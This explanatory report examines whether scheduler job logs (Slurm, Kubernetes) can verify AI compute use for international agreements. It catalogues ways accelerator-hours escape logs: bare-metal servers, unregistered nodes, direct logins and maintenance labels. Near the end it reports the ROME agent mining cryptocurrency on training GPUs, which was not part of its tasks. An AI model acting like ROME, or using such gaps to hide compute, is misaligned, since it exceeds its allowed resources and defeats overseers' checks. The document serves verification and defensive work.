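# Compute outside the declared scheduler: can job logs account for every accelerator-hour?

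## What is a job log, and what would make it complete?

Companies train and run AI models in data centers, on thousands of specialized chips working together. Many people share those chips, so the operator runs a scheduler, which is software that assigns each piece of work to particular machines and starts it there. The scheduler also writes a job log, which records the owner of each piece of work, its start and end times, and the machines it ran on. Operators need these logs for tasks such as billing, planning and finding faults. An inspector checking whether a company or government follows a rule on AI could ask for the same logs.

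A scheduler records only what passes through it. If someone starts a program on a machine another way, the log will contain no entry for it and no visible gap where the entry would have been. Every entry in a log can therefore be genuine even though the log omits work that the inspector would want to know about.

### One job, from submission to log entry

An accelerator is a chip built for AI computation, such as a GPU (graphics processing unit) or one of Google's TPUs. A node is a server that holds several accelerators, commonly eight. A cluster is many nodes connected by a fast network. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) defines a cluster loosely, as any amount of compute that can be viewed as a single system. A data center is the facility that houses the equipment, and it may contain more than one cluster.

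The examples from here on use an invented cluster of 1,250 nodes with 8 accelerators each, or 10,000 accelerators in total. An accelerator-hour is one accelerator available for one hour, whether it is working or idle. Over a 30-day month, or 720 hours, the cluster has 7,200,000 accelerator-hours.

Suppose the cluster runs Slurm, a widely used open-source scheduler maintained by SchedMD. According to SchedMD's *Quick Start User Guide*, Slurm allocates nodes to users for a period of time, starts and monitors work on those nodes, and manages the queue when users want more than the cluster has. A central program on a management node keeps track of the whole cluster, and a smaller program runs on every compute node.

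A researcher wants to train a model on 16 nodes and expects this to take less than two days. She writes a short script that requests 16 nodes for up to 48 hours and lists the commands to run, then submits it to a partition named "train". A partition is a named group of nodes with its own rules, such as who may use it and how long a job may run; partitions can overlap. Slurm gives the job a number and puts it in the queue. While the job waits, its status is "pending", and anyone who looks at the queue can see why: "Resources" if too few nodes are free, "Priority" if higher-priority jobs are ahead of it.

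Once 16 nodes come free, Slurm allocates them to the job. SchedMD's *Job Launch Design Guide* defines an allocation as "a claim on compute resources". Inside the allocation, the script starts one or more job steps, which are sets of tasks that may run in parallel on some or all of the nodes. The job ends when the script finishes or crashes, the time limit runs out, somebody cancels the job, or a node fails. The nodes then go back to the pool, and the job's record stays in a log file or a database, depending on how the administrator configured Slurm.

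SchedMD's manual page for *sacct*, the command that displays these records, lists more than a hundred fields. An inspector needs only a few of them to add up compute. The values below are invented for the researcher's job.

| Field | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| JobID | Number of the job | 48213 |
| User, Account | Who ran it, and the account it ran under | mlee, language-models |
| Partition | Group of nodes it ran in | train |
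| Submit | Time of submission | 3 March, 09:12 |
| Start, End | When it began and finished | 3 March, 14:00; 5 March, 08:00 |
| Elapsed | Running time | 1 day 18 hours |
| AllocNodes, NodeList | How many nodes, and which | 16; node0101 to node0116 |
| AllocTRES | "Trackable resources" that the job held, accelerators among them | 128 accelerators |
| State, ExitCode | How it ended | COMPLETED, 0 |

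The job held 128 accelerators for 42 hours, which makes 5,376 accelerator-hours, or about 0.07 percent of the month's total.

That figure measures how long the job held the accelerators, not how much computing they did. If the program had hung in its first minute and left 128 chips idle until the researcher noticed 42 hours later, the log would still show 5,376. Slurm can collect figures on how busy the accelerators were, but only through optional plugins, and it doesn't include those figures in its usage totals. The record also contains little about the job's purpose. It includes a name and the command that submitted the job, but Slurm keeps the script only if the administrator has turned that option on. An inspector couldn't tell from the fields above which model the researcher trained, or on what data.

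### Altered, untrue, or incomplete

A job log can be unreliable as evidence in three ways. Someone may have altered it, its entries may be false, or entries may be missing. Each problem needs a different check.

In an ordinary Slurm installation, the operator's own administrators can alter the job log, because the "root" user can read and write the log file by default. Some fields exist partly so that people can change them after they are recorded. For example, SchedMD documents commands that modify a job's comment and one of its exit codes.

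The standard protection is a digital signature. The signer runs the file through a function that reduces it to a short fingerprint, then combines the fingerprint with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the file still has the same fingerprint, and the check fails if even one digit of an end time has changed. An operator who holds the secret key could still edit last month's job log and sign the new version, so an inspector would want to collect each day's signature that same day.

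Checking the signature shows only whether the log has changed since the operator signed it. An entry that was false at signing stays false, and correcting it later would invalidate the signature just as tampering would.

A log can also contain false entries without anyone being dishonest. When a system fails to gather a measurement, the sacct command prints a zero, which looks the same as a measured zero. If an administrator has configured a resource with the "no_consume" option, the record shows an allocation of zero for it even when the job held it. Slurm can also overcount on clusters that let several jobs share the same resources. SchedMD's *sreport*, the manual page for Slurm's usage reports, warns that the accounting on such clusters "can easily grow to values greater than the actual utilization", and quotes the error message that administrators then find: "We have more allocated time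 than is possible."

A signature helps even less with missing entries, since it covers only what is in the file. The manual describes its subject as accounting information for "jobs invoked with Slurm". Work started another way, for example by logging in to a node directly, never became a Slurm job, so it is missing from the log without anyone having deleted an entry. A gap in the job numbers between 48213 and 48215 might suggest that an entry has disappeared, but a program that never entered the queue never received a number, so it leaves no gap.

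Entries can also be missing from a copy of the log even when the log itself contains them. By default, sacct shows only jobs since midnight on the local cluster, and users other than root see only their own jobs. If a job has run more than once under the same number, sacct shows only the latest run unless told otherwise. If a node had failed 20 hours into the researcher's job and Slurm had requeued the job and started it afresh, a default extract would omit the first run and its 2,560 accelerator-hours. An inspector can guard against this by specifying the query or, better, by watching someone run it.

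No query can recover hours on hardware that the scheduler has no record of. Slurm's utilization report divides the cluster's time into categories such as allocated, down and idle, and compares them with a total labeled "Reported". In SchedMD's sample, that total is 4,920 processor-minutes for one hour on 82 processors. SchedMD defines the total as the time "that records are available for", and nodes count toward it only while Slurm lists them as part of the cluster. If the configuration of the example cluster listed 1,200 of its 1,250 nodes, the total for the month would be 6,912,000 accelerator-hours. Even if the report accounted for all of them, it would omit 288,000 hours on the 50 unlisted nodes, because the total would exclude those nodes too. Any test of completeness therefore needs a total from outside the scheduler, such as a count of the hardware.

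Sastry and colleagues argue for governing AI through compute partly because compute can be "easily measured, reported, and verified". This seems about right for capacity, which is the number of chips multiplied by their speed and the hours. A job log reports how people used that capacity, which is much harder to establish.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider signatures made by the chip instead of the operator. These signatures rely on secure boot, a hardware feature meant to ensure that a chip runs only approved system software. If the chip also holds a secret key that the operator cannot read, the approved software can sign statements about what the chip has been doing. Such a signature would be evidence that a log entry is true as well as unaltered, because the operator no longer writes the entry. It would still prove nothing about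 a chip that sends no statements, so somebody has to know how many chips there are. The authors also see reasons to expect that attackers could break current versions of these features.

### Correct and complete declarations

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks what states declare about their nuclear material. It considers a declaration correct if what it states is true, and complete if it omits nothing it should contain. Baker and colleagues use this distinction as their starting point for AI. In their scheme, an operator (the Prover) declares the large clusters it owns and what it used them for, and an inspector (the Verifier) checks that those declarations are correct and complete.

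Completeness has been the harder of the two for the IAEA. Historically, inspections began by checking whether a state's first report was correct. The IAEA has written in its *Bulletin* that inspectors cannot deal effectively with the "completeness problem" unless the state cooperates closely. There has been legal argument over whether the agency has the authority to look for what a state left out, though practice since the early 1990s has been that it does. The IAEA (2022) states in its safeguards glossary that a comprehensive agreement covers all the nuclear material subject to it, not merely what the state has declared.

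Baker and colleagues found the pair too coarse for their purpose and split it into four subgoals:

- **1.A: declared uses are accurate.** The operator declares that job 48213 trained a certain model on certain data. Did it?
- **1.B: declared uses comply.** Granted that the declaration is accurate, did the training keep to the rules? An operator might declare quite honestly that its training data included prohibited biological sequences.
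- **2.A: known clusters have no undeclared uses.** The inspector knows about the 1,250 nodes. Did they do anything that the declaration omits?
- **2.B: no clusters are hidden.** A hidden cluster might sit inside a data center that the inspector already knows (2.B.1) or somewhere else entirely (2.B.2).

Subgoal 1.A corresponds to correctness in the IAEA's sense, and 2.A and 2.B together correspond to completeness. Subgoal 1.B is needed because a correct and complete declaration can still describe a violation. The four subgoals are meant to cover every case. Every use of compute is either declared or undeclared, and every undeclared use takes place on either a declared or an undeclared cluster, so if all four subgoals hold, no large-scale use can have broken the rules. By "large-scale" the authors mean thousands of high-end chips running for several months, and they accept that smaller uses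 may go undetected.

A job log helps with 1.A, since a claim that a model took three weeks to train on 2,000 accelerators should match some entries. It has little bearing on 1.B. It is necessary for 2.A but cannot be sufficient, because the question is whether the log is complete. It is almost useless for 2.B.

The glossary's objectives for states with comprehensive agreements are similar. Inspectors look for diversion of declared material, for undeclared production or processing at declared facilities, and for undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state. Undeclared production at a declared facility closely resembles 2.A. The IAEA gives the example of someone placing undeclared uranium targets in a safeguarded reactor, irradiating them to make plutonium, and removing them. The inspectors know about the reactor, and the records of its declared fuel could all be in order.

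An unlogged job on a node in the scheduler's configuration clearly falls under 2.A. An unregistered node, meaning a working server absent from that configuration, is harder to classify. If the operator declared the server in its hardware declaration but never connected it to Slurm, the server belongs to a known cluster and its use falls under 2.A. If the server is missing from the hardware declaration too, it looks more like 2.B.1, which covers undeclared equipment inside a known building. But 2.B.1 is an imperfect fit, because 2.B concerns large clusters and the 50 missing nodes in the example hold only 400 accelerators.

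The label matters because different checks serve different subgoals, and a case on the border between two subgoals can escape both checks. Baker and colleagues judge a verification regime by its weakest subgoal, because they expect a cheat to choose the violation least likely to be detected. But they note that small violations under several subgoals can add up to a large one. If the 50 unregistered nodes ran all month, and unlogged jobs on the other 1,200 used another 288,000 accelerator-hours, the total would be 8 percent of the cluster's capacity, but a check on either alone would find only 4 percent. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest setting the threshold for each subgoal lower than the threshold for the whole, for instance at half.

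## How do accelerators come to work outside the declared scheduler?

Work can bypass the declared scheduler for ordinary reasons. A customer may rent whole servers, or the team that serves a model to the public may choose different software from the team that trained it. An engineer may log in to a faulty server to test it. New servers may start running before anyone has added them to the scheduler's configuration. The operator may have good records of all this work, but they won't be in the log it submits to inspectors, because that log comes from the declared scheduler, which is Slurm in the example cluster.

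### Servers reserved as bare metal

Bare metal means a whole server that a user or team receives without a scheduler or a virtual machine between them and the hardware. People ask for it so they can choose their own operating system, drivers and scheduler. NVIDIA, which rents accelerators as well as designing them, requires its cloud suppliers to let it create, delete, list and restart servers through a programming interface and install its own operating system on them (NVIDIA, 2026). The supplier's software therefore allocates servers to customers but does not schedule the jobs they run.

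Suppose the operator of the example cluster lends 50 nodes to a robotics team for the month. If an administrator removes those nodes from Slurm's configuration, their 288,000 accelerator-hours disappear from both the log and the total. If she leaves them in but marks them unavailable, the hours count as down time, even though the accelerators may have worked all month. The robotics team might install a second copy of Slurm on the nodes, which would produce a usable job log, but the inspector would get that log only by asking for it.

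Other records should show at least that the team had the servers. NVIDIA requires suppliers to report, for each node, an identifier that stays the same through repairs, the hardware type, the number of GPUs, the account and project that hold it, and whether it is on and in use. Suppliers must also provide the serial numbers of the installed parts, or stable substitutes. Metering of dedicated servers must be accurate to within 0.1 percent a month, which for the robotics team's nodes would be 288 accelerator-hours. The records also include logs of traffic entering and leaving the network, and event logs from the small management computer that controls each server's power.

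NVIDIA distinguishes "reserved" capacity, which a supplier has committed to one customer but may not yet have handed over, from "in-use" capacity, which is assigned to a running server, cluster or workload. An inspector therefore has to treat a bill for 288,000 reserved hours as an upper limit on the work done.

Under the same requirements, suppliers may not hand over new capacity by phone, Slack or email, and must list it in a central index. Presumably some suppliers had been handing it over informally. Compliance is not guaranteed, since NVIDIA tests it where it can and elsewhere relies partly on suppliers' self-assessments. A company that lends its own servers to its staff has signed no such contract and may never issue a bill.

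### A second scheduler beside the first

Slurm is designed for work that starts, runs for a while and finishes. But a service that provides a model to users has to stay up, and demand for it rises and falls through the day. Trappen, Keßler and colleagues (2025) argue in *Automated Dynamic AI Inference Scaling on HPC-Infrastructure* that the usual way of running a supercomputer adapts poorly to this kind of work. On the RAMSES supercomputer, they combined Slurm with Kubernetes, an open-source system that runs software in self-contained packages called containers. Kubernetes places containers on nodes in small groups called pods.

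Many sites run both Slurm and Kubernetes. *Isambard-AI* (2024) reports that the designers of a British AI supercomputer chose Slurm first because it was quicker to set up, but that offering Kubernetes was a primary goal because it was becoming the machine learning community's preferred choice. The simplest way to run both is to divide the nodes between them. Slurm's log then covers the training nodes, and Kubernetes has separate records for the serving nodes.

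Sharing nodes between Slurm and Kubernetes saves hardware but complicates the accounting. CoreWeave, a GPU cloud company, sells a product called SUNK that lets the two systems share nodes. According to CoreWeave's *Schedule Kubernetes Pods with the SUNK Pod Scheduler*, if a pod's settings specify SUNK as its scheduler, SUNK creates a placeholder job in Slurm, and Slurm picks a node and reserves the GPUs for the pod. The pod's hours therefore enter Slurm's log even though the pod is not a Slurm job.

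A pod that doesn't name SUNK goes to the standard Kubernetes scheduler and gets no placeholder. CoreWeave calls such pods "invisible to Slurm". Slurm may list the node as idle and send it a job, which then competes with the pod for the same GPUs. CoreWeave warns that this can lead to unexpected "drains", in which Slurm stops giving a node new jobs. An inspector could therefore look for a run of unexplained drains in Slurm's records, but this would be weak evidence because faulty hardware also causes drains.

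Even the placeholder jobs contain little information. By default, the owner is the "root" user, and the account name and comment are optional. One pod holding a full node for the month would add 5,760 accelerator-hours to the log under root's name. The inspector could add up the hours from the log, but would have to find the pod in Kubernetes to learn whose work it was.

SchedMD has been developing something similar, and its *Slinky Slurm Operator* describes a plugin that leaves Kubernetes' scheduling decisions to Slurm, so that Slurm has "a complete view" of both kinds of work. The view is complete only if every pod goes through the plugin, which depends on how the site has configured it. An inspector would want to see the configuration as well as the log.

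Kubernetes keeps its own records. Its central program, the API server, receives requests to create and delete pods, and NVIDIA requires suppliers to let customers view or export the server's logs. NVIDIA also asks for storage measurements by pod and by Slurm job number, where these apply. If a pod read large amounts of training data on a node that Slurm listed as idle, the reads should appear in those measurements.

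GPU monitoring provides another useful record. NVIDIA's *Running Large-Scale GPU Workloads on Kubernetes with Slurm* describes a setup in which short scripts run whenever a Slurm job starts or ends and record which job is using which GPU. The monitoring program then attaches the job number to its measurements. A pod placed by the standard scheduler would not trigger those scripts, so its GPUs would appear busy with no job number attached.

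### A scheduler inside another scheduler's allocation

A second scheduler can also run inside the first. For example, a researcher with several hundred short experiments might not want to queue for each one. She asks Slurm for 64 nodes for 14 days and starts her own small scheduler in that allocation, which hands out the experiments one after another. Slurm's log shows a single job that held 512 accelerators for 336 hours, or 172,032 accelerator-hours. If her scheduler launches each experiment as a Slurm job step, Slurm records the steps too. If it uses its own launching mechanism, the log contains nothing about what happened inside the job.

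No hours are missing in this case, so compute accounting would find nothing wrong, but the inspector lacks information about how the hours were used. The hundreds of experiments might have belonged to several people and trained several models, but the log lists one owner and one command for all of them. This is a problem for what Baker and colleagues call subgoal 1.A, the accuracy of declared uses, and the inspector would need the inner scheduler's log to resolve it.

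At some of the largest sites, Slurm itself is the inner scheduler. According to SchedMD's *Slurm and or vs Kubernetes*, by 2023 CoreWeave managed its bare-metal servers with Kubernetes and ran Slurm on top, including for a benchmark run on 3,584 GPUs. NVIDIA now does the same on clusters of more than 1,000 nodes and 8,000 GPUs. Each Slurm node is a Kubernetes pod, normally one per server, and Kubernetes does not schedule the jobs that run there (SchedMD, 2025). Kubernetes therefore records only a long-lived pod for each server, while Slurm's log records all the individual training runs.

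An inspector with only the Kubernetes records would know how long each server belonged to Slurm, but not what it did in that time. The Slurm log lists the jobs, but it doesn't cover servers that weren't running a Slurm pod at the time. The number of such servers can change from hour to hour. NVIDIA describes automatic scaling that grows or shrinks a Slurm cluster between a single pod and every available node.

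If the example cluster worked this way and gave 250 nodes to Kubernetes services for eight hours every night, Slurm's total would fall by 16,000 accelerator-hours a night, or 480,000 over the month, which is 6.7 percent of capacity. Slurm's reported utilization might still be excellent, without anyone hiding anything, because nodes would leave the total whenever Slurm had no jobs for them. SUNK's placeholder jobs avoid this problem because they keep the nodes in Slurm while the pods use them.

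### Processes started directly on a node

Administrators and users often log in to a node over SSH, the standard protocol for remote login. A user may want to check on a running job, and an administrator may need to find a fault, update a driver, or test the accelerators after a repair. A thorough test can keep all eight accelerators busy for hours.

Slurm has an optional module to deal with this. According to SchedMD's *pam_slurm_adopt*, the module turns away users who have no job running on the node. If a user has a job there, the module "adopts" the session into that job, so that Slurm accounts for the session's processes and stops them when the job ends. The module always admits the root user, without checking Slurm's configuration. A site can also exempt other administrators. Depending on the settings, an exempt administrator's session either joins a job she already has on the node or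 stays outside Slurm's accounting.

These exemptions are sensible, since someone has to be able to enter a node when Slurm itself is broken. But they also mean that the people with the most control over the cluster are the least likely to have their direct work logged.

The module can also fail. In *pam_slurm_adopt*, a message to the Slurm users' mailing list, Fritz Ratnasamy (2026) reported that his site had blocked logins by users without a job. He then requested a session with 2 gigabytes of memory, logged in to the same node over SSH, and created a 4-gigabyte variable without an error. When he ended the original session, the SSH connection stayed open. He asked whether he was missing something, and a configuration mistake at his site would explain the result. But an inspector can't assume that an installed module is configured correctly, and SchedMD cautions that multi-factor login may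 interfere with adoption.

Kubernetes has something comparable in static pods, which a node's own agent starts without waiting for the API server. They are mainly used to run the API server and other central components, which can't rely on the API server to start them. According to Kubernetes' *Static Pods* (2026), the agent automatically tries to create a "mirror pod", a central entry that makes the static pod visible but can't be used to control it. So a static pod should leave a record in the same place as other pods.

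Slurm's total accelerator-hours still add up when a process started directly in Linux uses the accelerators. Slurm counts those hours as idle if the node was otherwise free, or as part of someone else's job if that job was holding the accelerators.

A login to the node should appear in its system log. NVIDIA requires its suppliers to keep audit logs of logins and administrative commands, including who acted, when, from what address and on which server. It also defines "break-glass access" as emergency access with special privileges, which must have a named user, expire automatically and be reviewed promptly. Because a root user can alter files on the node, log copies already sent to a central store are better evidence than the originals.

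These records may be deleted before an inspector needs them. NVIDIA's minimum retention period is 30 days for audit logs and one day for server console output, though it prefers 30 days for console output too. Hardware measurements may last longer. NVIDIA's *Telemetry and Observability* describes a design that keeps them in fast storage for one or two weeks and in an archive for months to years. An inspector who arrives three months after the event might find that eight GPUs were busy on a Sunday night but be unable to learn who had logged in.

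### Nodes that the scheduler does not list

Slurm traditionally reads its list of nodes from a configuration file that an administrator writes. SchedMD's *Dynamic Nodes* describes two newer methods, available since version 22.05, in which a node registers itself when its copy of Slurm starts or an administrator adds it with a command. Administrators can delete nodes added in either way if no job is running on them and no reservation includes them, but deleting a node from Slurm doesn't switch off the server.

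The most harmless reason for a node to be unlisted is that it is new. Engineers install servers in batches and test them, often for weeks, before opening them to users. Slurm's FUTURE state is for nodes that an administrator has defined but not yet brought into service. In *FUTURE nodes do not return to idle on slurmctld restart*, Kirk (2025) told the users' mailing list that a group of new nodes had started up and become available as expected. When his site restarted Slurm's central program, the nodes went back to FUTURE and stopped accepting jobs, though they were still running and could still communicate with the program. They stayed that way until someone restarted Slurm on each node.

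Nodes in the FUTURE state are easy to overlook. Carmona Antoranz (2026), a software engineer at NVIDIA, created one and asked Slurm to display it, but Slurm returned "not found". The node appeared once he added an option to include FUTURE nodes. Slurm has treated rented cloud nodes similarly. Samuel (2019) explained in *status of cloud nodes* that they exist in Slurm's internal tables but that ordinary commands don't show them until a job is using them. An inspector should therefore specify the command options when asking for a list of nodes, as when asking for a list of jobs.

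Running Slurm inside Kubernetes has produced another kind of unregistered node. A pod can start up healthy but fail to register with its Slurm cluster, so a working server receives no jobs. NVIDIA reports that version 1.1.0 of the software it uses detects these pods and recreates them automatically.

An inspector looking for nodes that Slurm has never listed would start with records from before they were due to join, such as purchase orders, delivery notes and the provisioning system's entries for operating system installations. The inspector could also check records of network ports and electricity use, since every node needs both.

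### Where the hours go

In each arrangement in the table below, 50 nodes of the example cluster run all month outside ordinary Slurm jobs and supply 288,000 of the cluster's 7,200,000 accelerator-hours.

| How the 50 nodes worked | Slurm's total for the month | Where Slurm's report puts the 288,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Bare metal, removed from Slurm | 6,912,000 | Nowhere |
| Bare metal, left in Slurm but marked unavailable | 7,200,000 | Down |
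| Kubernetes pods with placeholder jobs | 7,200,000 | Allocated, possibly to root |
| Kubernetes pods without placeholder jobs | 7,200,000 | Idle, or down if conflicts drain the nodes |
| Processes an administrator started on free nodes | 7,200,000 | Idle |
| Nodes never registered with Slurm | 6,912,000 | Nowhere |

Counting the hardware would expose the missing hours only if the nodes are absent from Slurm. In the other arrangements, Slurm's total is correct and its categories add up to it. The unexplained remainder is the time left after subtracting logged jobs and documented idle, down and maintenance time, so work on a node that Slurm lists as idle would leave no remainder. To find that work, an inspector needs something other than Slurm's label to show whether the node was idle.

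### Unauthorized use, and how it came to light

The operator doesn't always know about the unlogged work. Most documented cases on shared clusters involve cryptocurrency mining, in which a computer earns digital coins by doing many repetitive calculations.

According to EdScoop's *How Clemson keeps cryptominers off its supercomputer*, staff at Clemson University in South Carolina noticed that several nodes of their Palmetto cluster were at full processor and memory load although nobody was using them. They combined server measurements with logs and network data, and over the following days traced the load to mining under a student's account. Someone had hacked the account without the student's knowledge.

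The nodes in this case had ordinary processors, but the method would also work for accelerators. Staff compared what the machines were doing with what they were supposed to be doing, and noticed a mismatch because the nodes should have been quiet. Scott Helme, a security researcher quoted in the same article, pointed out that heavy load on a supercomputer can look normal. If the miner had shared nodes with a researcher's large job, a reading of 100 percent would not have seemed unusual.

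Other cases surfaced through security work or internal correspondence. In 2014 a member of Harvard University used its 14,000-core Odyssey cluster to mine Dogecoin, and Digital Trends' *Student secretly used Harvard’s supercomputer to mine Dogecoin* says that the mining was discovered through an internal email to officials. In 2020 several European supercomputing centers shut down or disconnected systems after discovering break-ins, and the lost computing time was a secondary matter. TechRadar's *Hackers turn supercomputers into cryptocurrency mining rigs* reports that the University of Edinburgh disabled access to its ARCHER machine because of an attack on the login nodes, and that five clusters in the German state of Baden-Württemberg shut down the same day.

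*Crypto-Hotwire* (2021) describes how one university routinely learns about mining on its computers. Partner institutions and government agencies tell the university when one of its machines has been communicating with infected ones. The university's own monitoring detects traffic to mining servers, and individual machines send alerts about unusual behavior. Staff examine the suspect machine in person after any of these warnings.

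Two of those three warnings depend on the miner communicating with outside systems. An unlogged training run can avoid this by reading data already in the building and exchanging results only with neighboring nodes, so monitoring outside traffic would reveal nothing unusual. The universities also had a strong incentive to find the miners, but if the operator itself is responsible for the unlogged work, it controls the network monitoring and server measurements as well as the job log.

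The most recent case involved an AI agent, a model that can run programs and use other tools by itself. A team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba was training the agent, called ROME, by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks repeatedly and training strengthens whatever scored well. According to the team's paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), the cloud firewall reported a burst of policy violations from the training servers one morning, including traffic that resembled mining. The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs.

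The team then compared the times of the firewall alerts with its system measurements and training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code, and the model's logs showed it starting the actions responsible. These included mining cryptocurrency on GPUs assigned to its training, which was not part of its tasks. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) brought the incident to wider attention. All the details come from the developers' own account, which does not state how many GPUs or hours were involved.

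The mining ran on GPUs that the team had provisioned for training. A job log would have correctly listed those GPUs as allocated to the training run for the whole period, so an inspector adding up accelerator-hours would have found none missing.

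## What happens to hours booked as maintenance, downtime or idle?

Besides the total called Reported, Slurm's utilization report has five categories: Allocated, Down, PlannedDown, Idle and Planned. These record the state Slurm gave each node and, like the hours in a job log, don't measure computing. For example, the accelerators in a node marked down may be running a test at full load.

### The report, column by column

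The middle column below paraphrases SchedMD's current manual page.

| Category | When Slurm counts a node's time here | What the accelerators might be doing |
|---|---|---|
| Allocated | A job is running on the node, or an ordinary reservation covers it | Training, waiting for data, or nothing |
| Down | The node is down or fully drained; if the site turns this on, also when Slurm's central program isn't responding | Tests after a repair, or bare-metal work |
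| PlannedDown | A reservation with the MAINT flag but not the IGNORE_JOBS flag covers the node, or its state is FUTURE or POWERED_DOWN | Burn-in tests on new servers, driver updates, or nothing |
| Planned | The node is free and jobs are waiting, but time or size limits stop them from starting | Usually nothing |
| Idle | None of the above applies | Usually nothing, but Slurm doesn't check |
| Reported | Slurm has records for the node | Any of the above |

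A reservation sets nodes aside for particular users for a period. If an administrator reserves 20 nodes of the example cluster for a team for a week and the team submits no jobs, Slurm still counts all 26,880 accelerator-hours as Allocated and divides them evenly among the users who could have used the nodes. The job log has no entries for those hours, so the logged jobs' hours can total less than Allocated for an innocent reason.

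Planned time arises when, for example, a job needs 64 nodes, only 50 are free, and Slurm keeps those 50 empty until 14 more become available. Administrators have found this category confusing. In *Determining Cluster Usage Rate*, Young (2021) asked the Slurm users' mailing list how to measure a cluster's utilization, and one respondent called the manual's wording "somewhat nebulous". The column for planned time was then called Reserved, although it didn't cover ordinary reservations.

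Another reply contained a real report, from the Niflheim cluster in Denmark for 13 May 2021. Its processors were 98.22 percent allocated and 0 percent idle, but its memory was 86.52 percent allocated and 13.38 percent idle. The report counts processors by default, so a job that took all of a node's processors but only two of its eight accelerators would make the node look fully used. An inspector has to request the accelerator figures by name.

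The categories usually add up to Reported, but this is weak evidence that they are right, because Slurm calculates Idle by subtracting the other four from Reported. If a running job still holds an accelerator that an administrator has drained, Slurm counts the accelerator as both Allocated and Down, and it reduces Down if the sum exceeds Reported. In SchedMD's own sample report, the five categories add up to 5,159 processor-minutes, which is 239 more than the total of 4,920, because the figure 239 appears under both PlannedDown and Planned.

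The definitions also change between versions, so an inspector should record which version of Slurm produced the report. For example, the definition of Down in Debian's *sreport.1*, a copy of the manual page for Slurm 25.05, does not mention individually drained accelerators. No version counts unregistered nodes, so even a balanced report gives no information about them.

### Maintenance reservations and partitions

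Administrators usually close a cluster for maintenance by reserving all its nodes. According to SchedMD's *Advanced Resource Reservation Guide*, the MAINT flag marks the reservation as maintenance for accounting, and the IGNORE_JOBS flag lets an administrator create it while jobs are still running on the nodes. The guide's example of a full shutdown uses both flags.

That combination keeps the shutdown out of PlannedDown. The utilization report does not track reservations with IGNORE_JOBS, because jobs may keep running inside them and Slurm could count those jobs incorrectly. By the manual's definitions, the shutdown hours would appear as Down if the administrator drained the nodes, and otherwise as Idle or Planned.

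Sites flag maintenance differently. *Reservations / Maintenances*, from the Berlin Institute of Health (BIH), shows a two-day reservation of all 236 nodes in September 2021 with both flags. Bodhi HPC's *Admin Guide* describes a 24-hour shutdown every month with MAINT alone. A one-day shutdown of the example cluster would take 240,000 accelerator-hours, or 3.3 percent of the month. These hours would appear as PlannedDown with Bodhi's settings but elsewhere with BIH's, so a site can show zero PlannedDown hours even if it had maintenance.

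Engineers can also submit tests as Slurm jobs inside a maintenance reservation. Unless the reservation has the IGNORE_JOBS flag, the utilization report counts the hours of these jobs as part of the reservation's time. A burn-in test then appears as a job in the job log and as PlannedDown in the utilization report, so an inspector who added the two would count its hours twice. Slurm's reservation report helps because it can list each reservation's flags, nodes and dates, and how much of its time had jobs running.

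Some sites instead move suspect nodes to a maintenance partition. Jobs there count as Allocated, like any others, and SchedMD warns that a partition "would fail to capture the maintenance nature of their use". It suggests placing a MAINT reservation with no end date on the faulty node. This records the purpose, but the node's time can be counted as PlannedDown for months while the root user runs whatever the investigation requires. An inspector would want a reason for any such reservation that lasts longer than an ordinary repair.

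### What accelerators do while they are out of service

Large training jobs stop when a single node fails, so operators test nodes often. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) describes how this works on two Meta clusters that run Slurm. Health checks run every five minutes, and Slurm can also run checks before and after each job. The checks look for problems such as inaccessible GPUs, memory errors and missing file systems. Slurm removes a node immediately after a serious failure, or when its current job ends if the failure is milder. The node then stays unavailable until it passes every check.

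Some of the tests are much heavier. *SIGMA* (2025), from Microsoft Research, reports on a cluster of up to 2,144 accelerators of a new type, where many jobs were failing within 5 to 20 minutes. The team began validating each node before giving it to a job. Validation took an average of 28.75 hours per node returning to service in March 2025 and 4.23 hours by July. The platform "cordons" a node during validation, so the scheduler sends it no jobs while its accelerators run the tests.

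Burn-in tests do something similar for new servers, running them at high load so that weak parts fail before customers depend on them. After a repair, engineers may rerun the program that crashed. After updating firmware, the software stored in the hardware itself, they need to check that the chips still compute correctly. *SIGMA* describes a comparable check for new accelerators. The team trained parts of a model for ten steps on both new and established hardware, compared the results, and investigated any similarity score below 0.99.

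These tests use the same arithmetic and network operations as training, so a busy accelerator on a down node is not evidence of a violation. The number of hours is more informative. Kokolis and colleagues counted 6.5 failures per thousand node-days on the larger Meta cluster, in jobs using more than 128 GPUs. At that rate, the example cluster would have about 244 failures a month. If each led to 4.23 hours of testing on eight accelerators, testing would take about 8,250 accelerator-hours a month, or 0.1 percent of capacity. The 28.75-hour tests would take about 56,000, or 0.8 percent.

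The failure rate on that Meta cluster varied between roughly 2.5 and 17.5 over the year. Even the highest rate combined with the longest tests would put testing after repairs at only 2.1 percent of accelerator-hours. An operator who attributed 288,000 accelerator-hours, or 4 percent, to such testing would therefore need to explain the difference. A batch of new servers in burn-in could account for it, and delivery notes would show whether one had arrived.

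### Hot spares

A hot spare is a working server kept ready to replace one that fails. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes four spare servers in addition to the 60 that trained a language model, or 6.25 percent of all 64. *SIGMA* puts the capacity reserved for backups at 3.37 percent.

*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) explains how the company chooses the number of spare machines. The company estimates each machine's chance of failing on a given day from past data, assumes that machines fail independently, and uses the binomial distribution to find how many are likely to fail together. At the failure rate of Meta's larger cluster, about eight of the example cluster's 1,250 nodes would fail on an average day, and 15 spares would be enough on 99 percent of days. If each repair took three days, the pool would need to be more than twice as large.

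*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) gave a higher estimate, projecting that larger systems would need 5 to 20 percent extra capacity to handle GPU failures. A claim that 50 of the example cluster's nodes were spares is therefore plausible. An inspector could test it by asking which failed nodes the spares replaced, and when.

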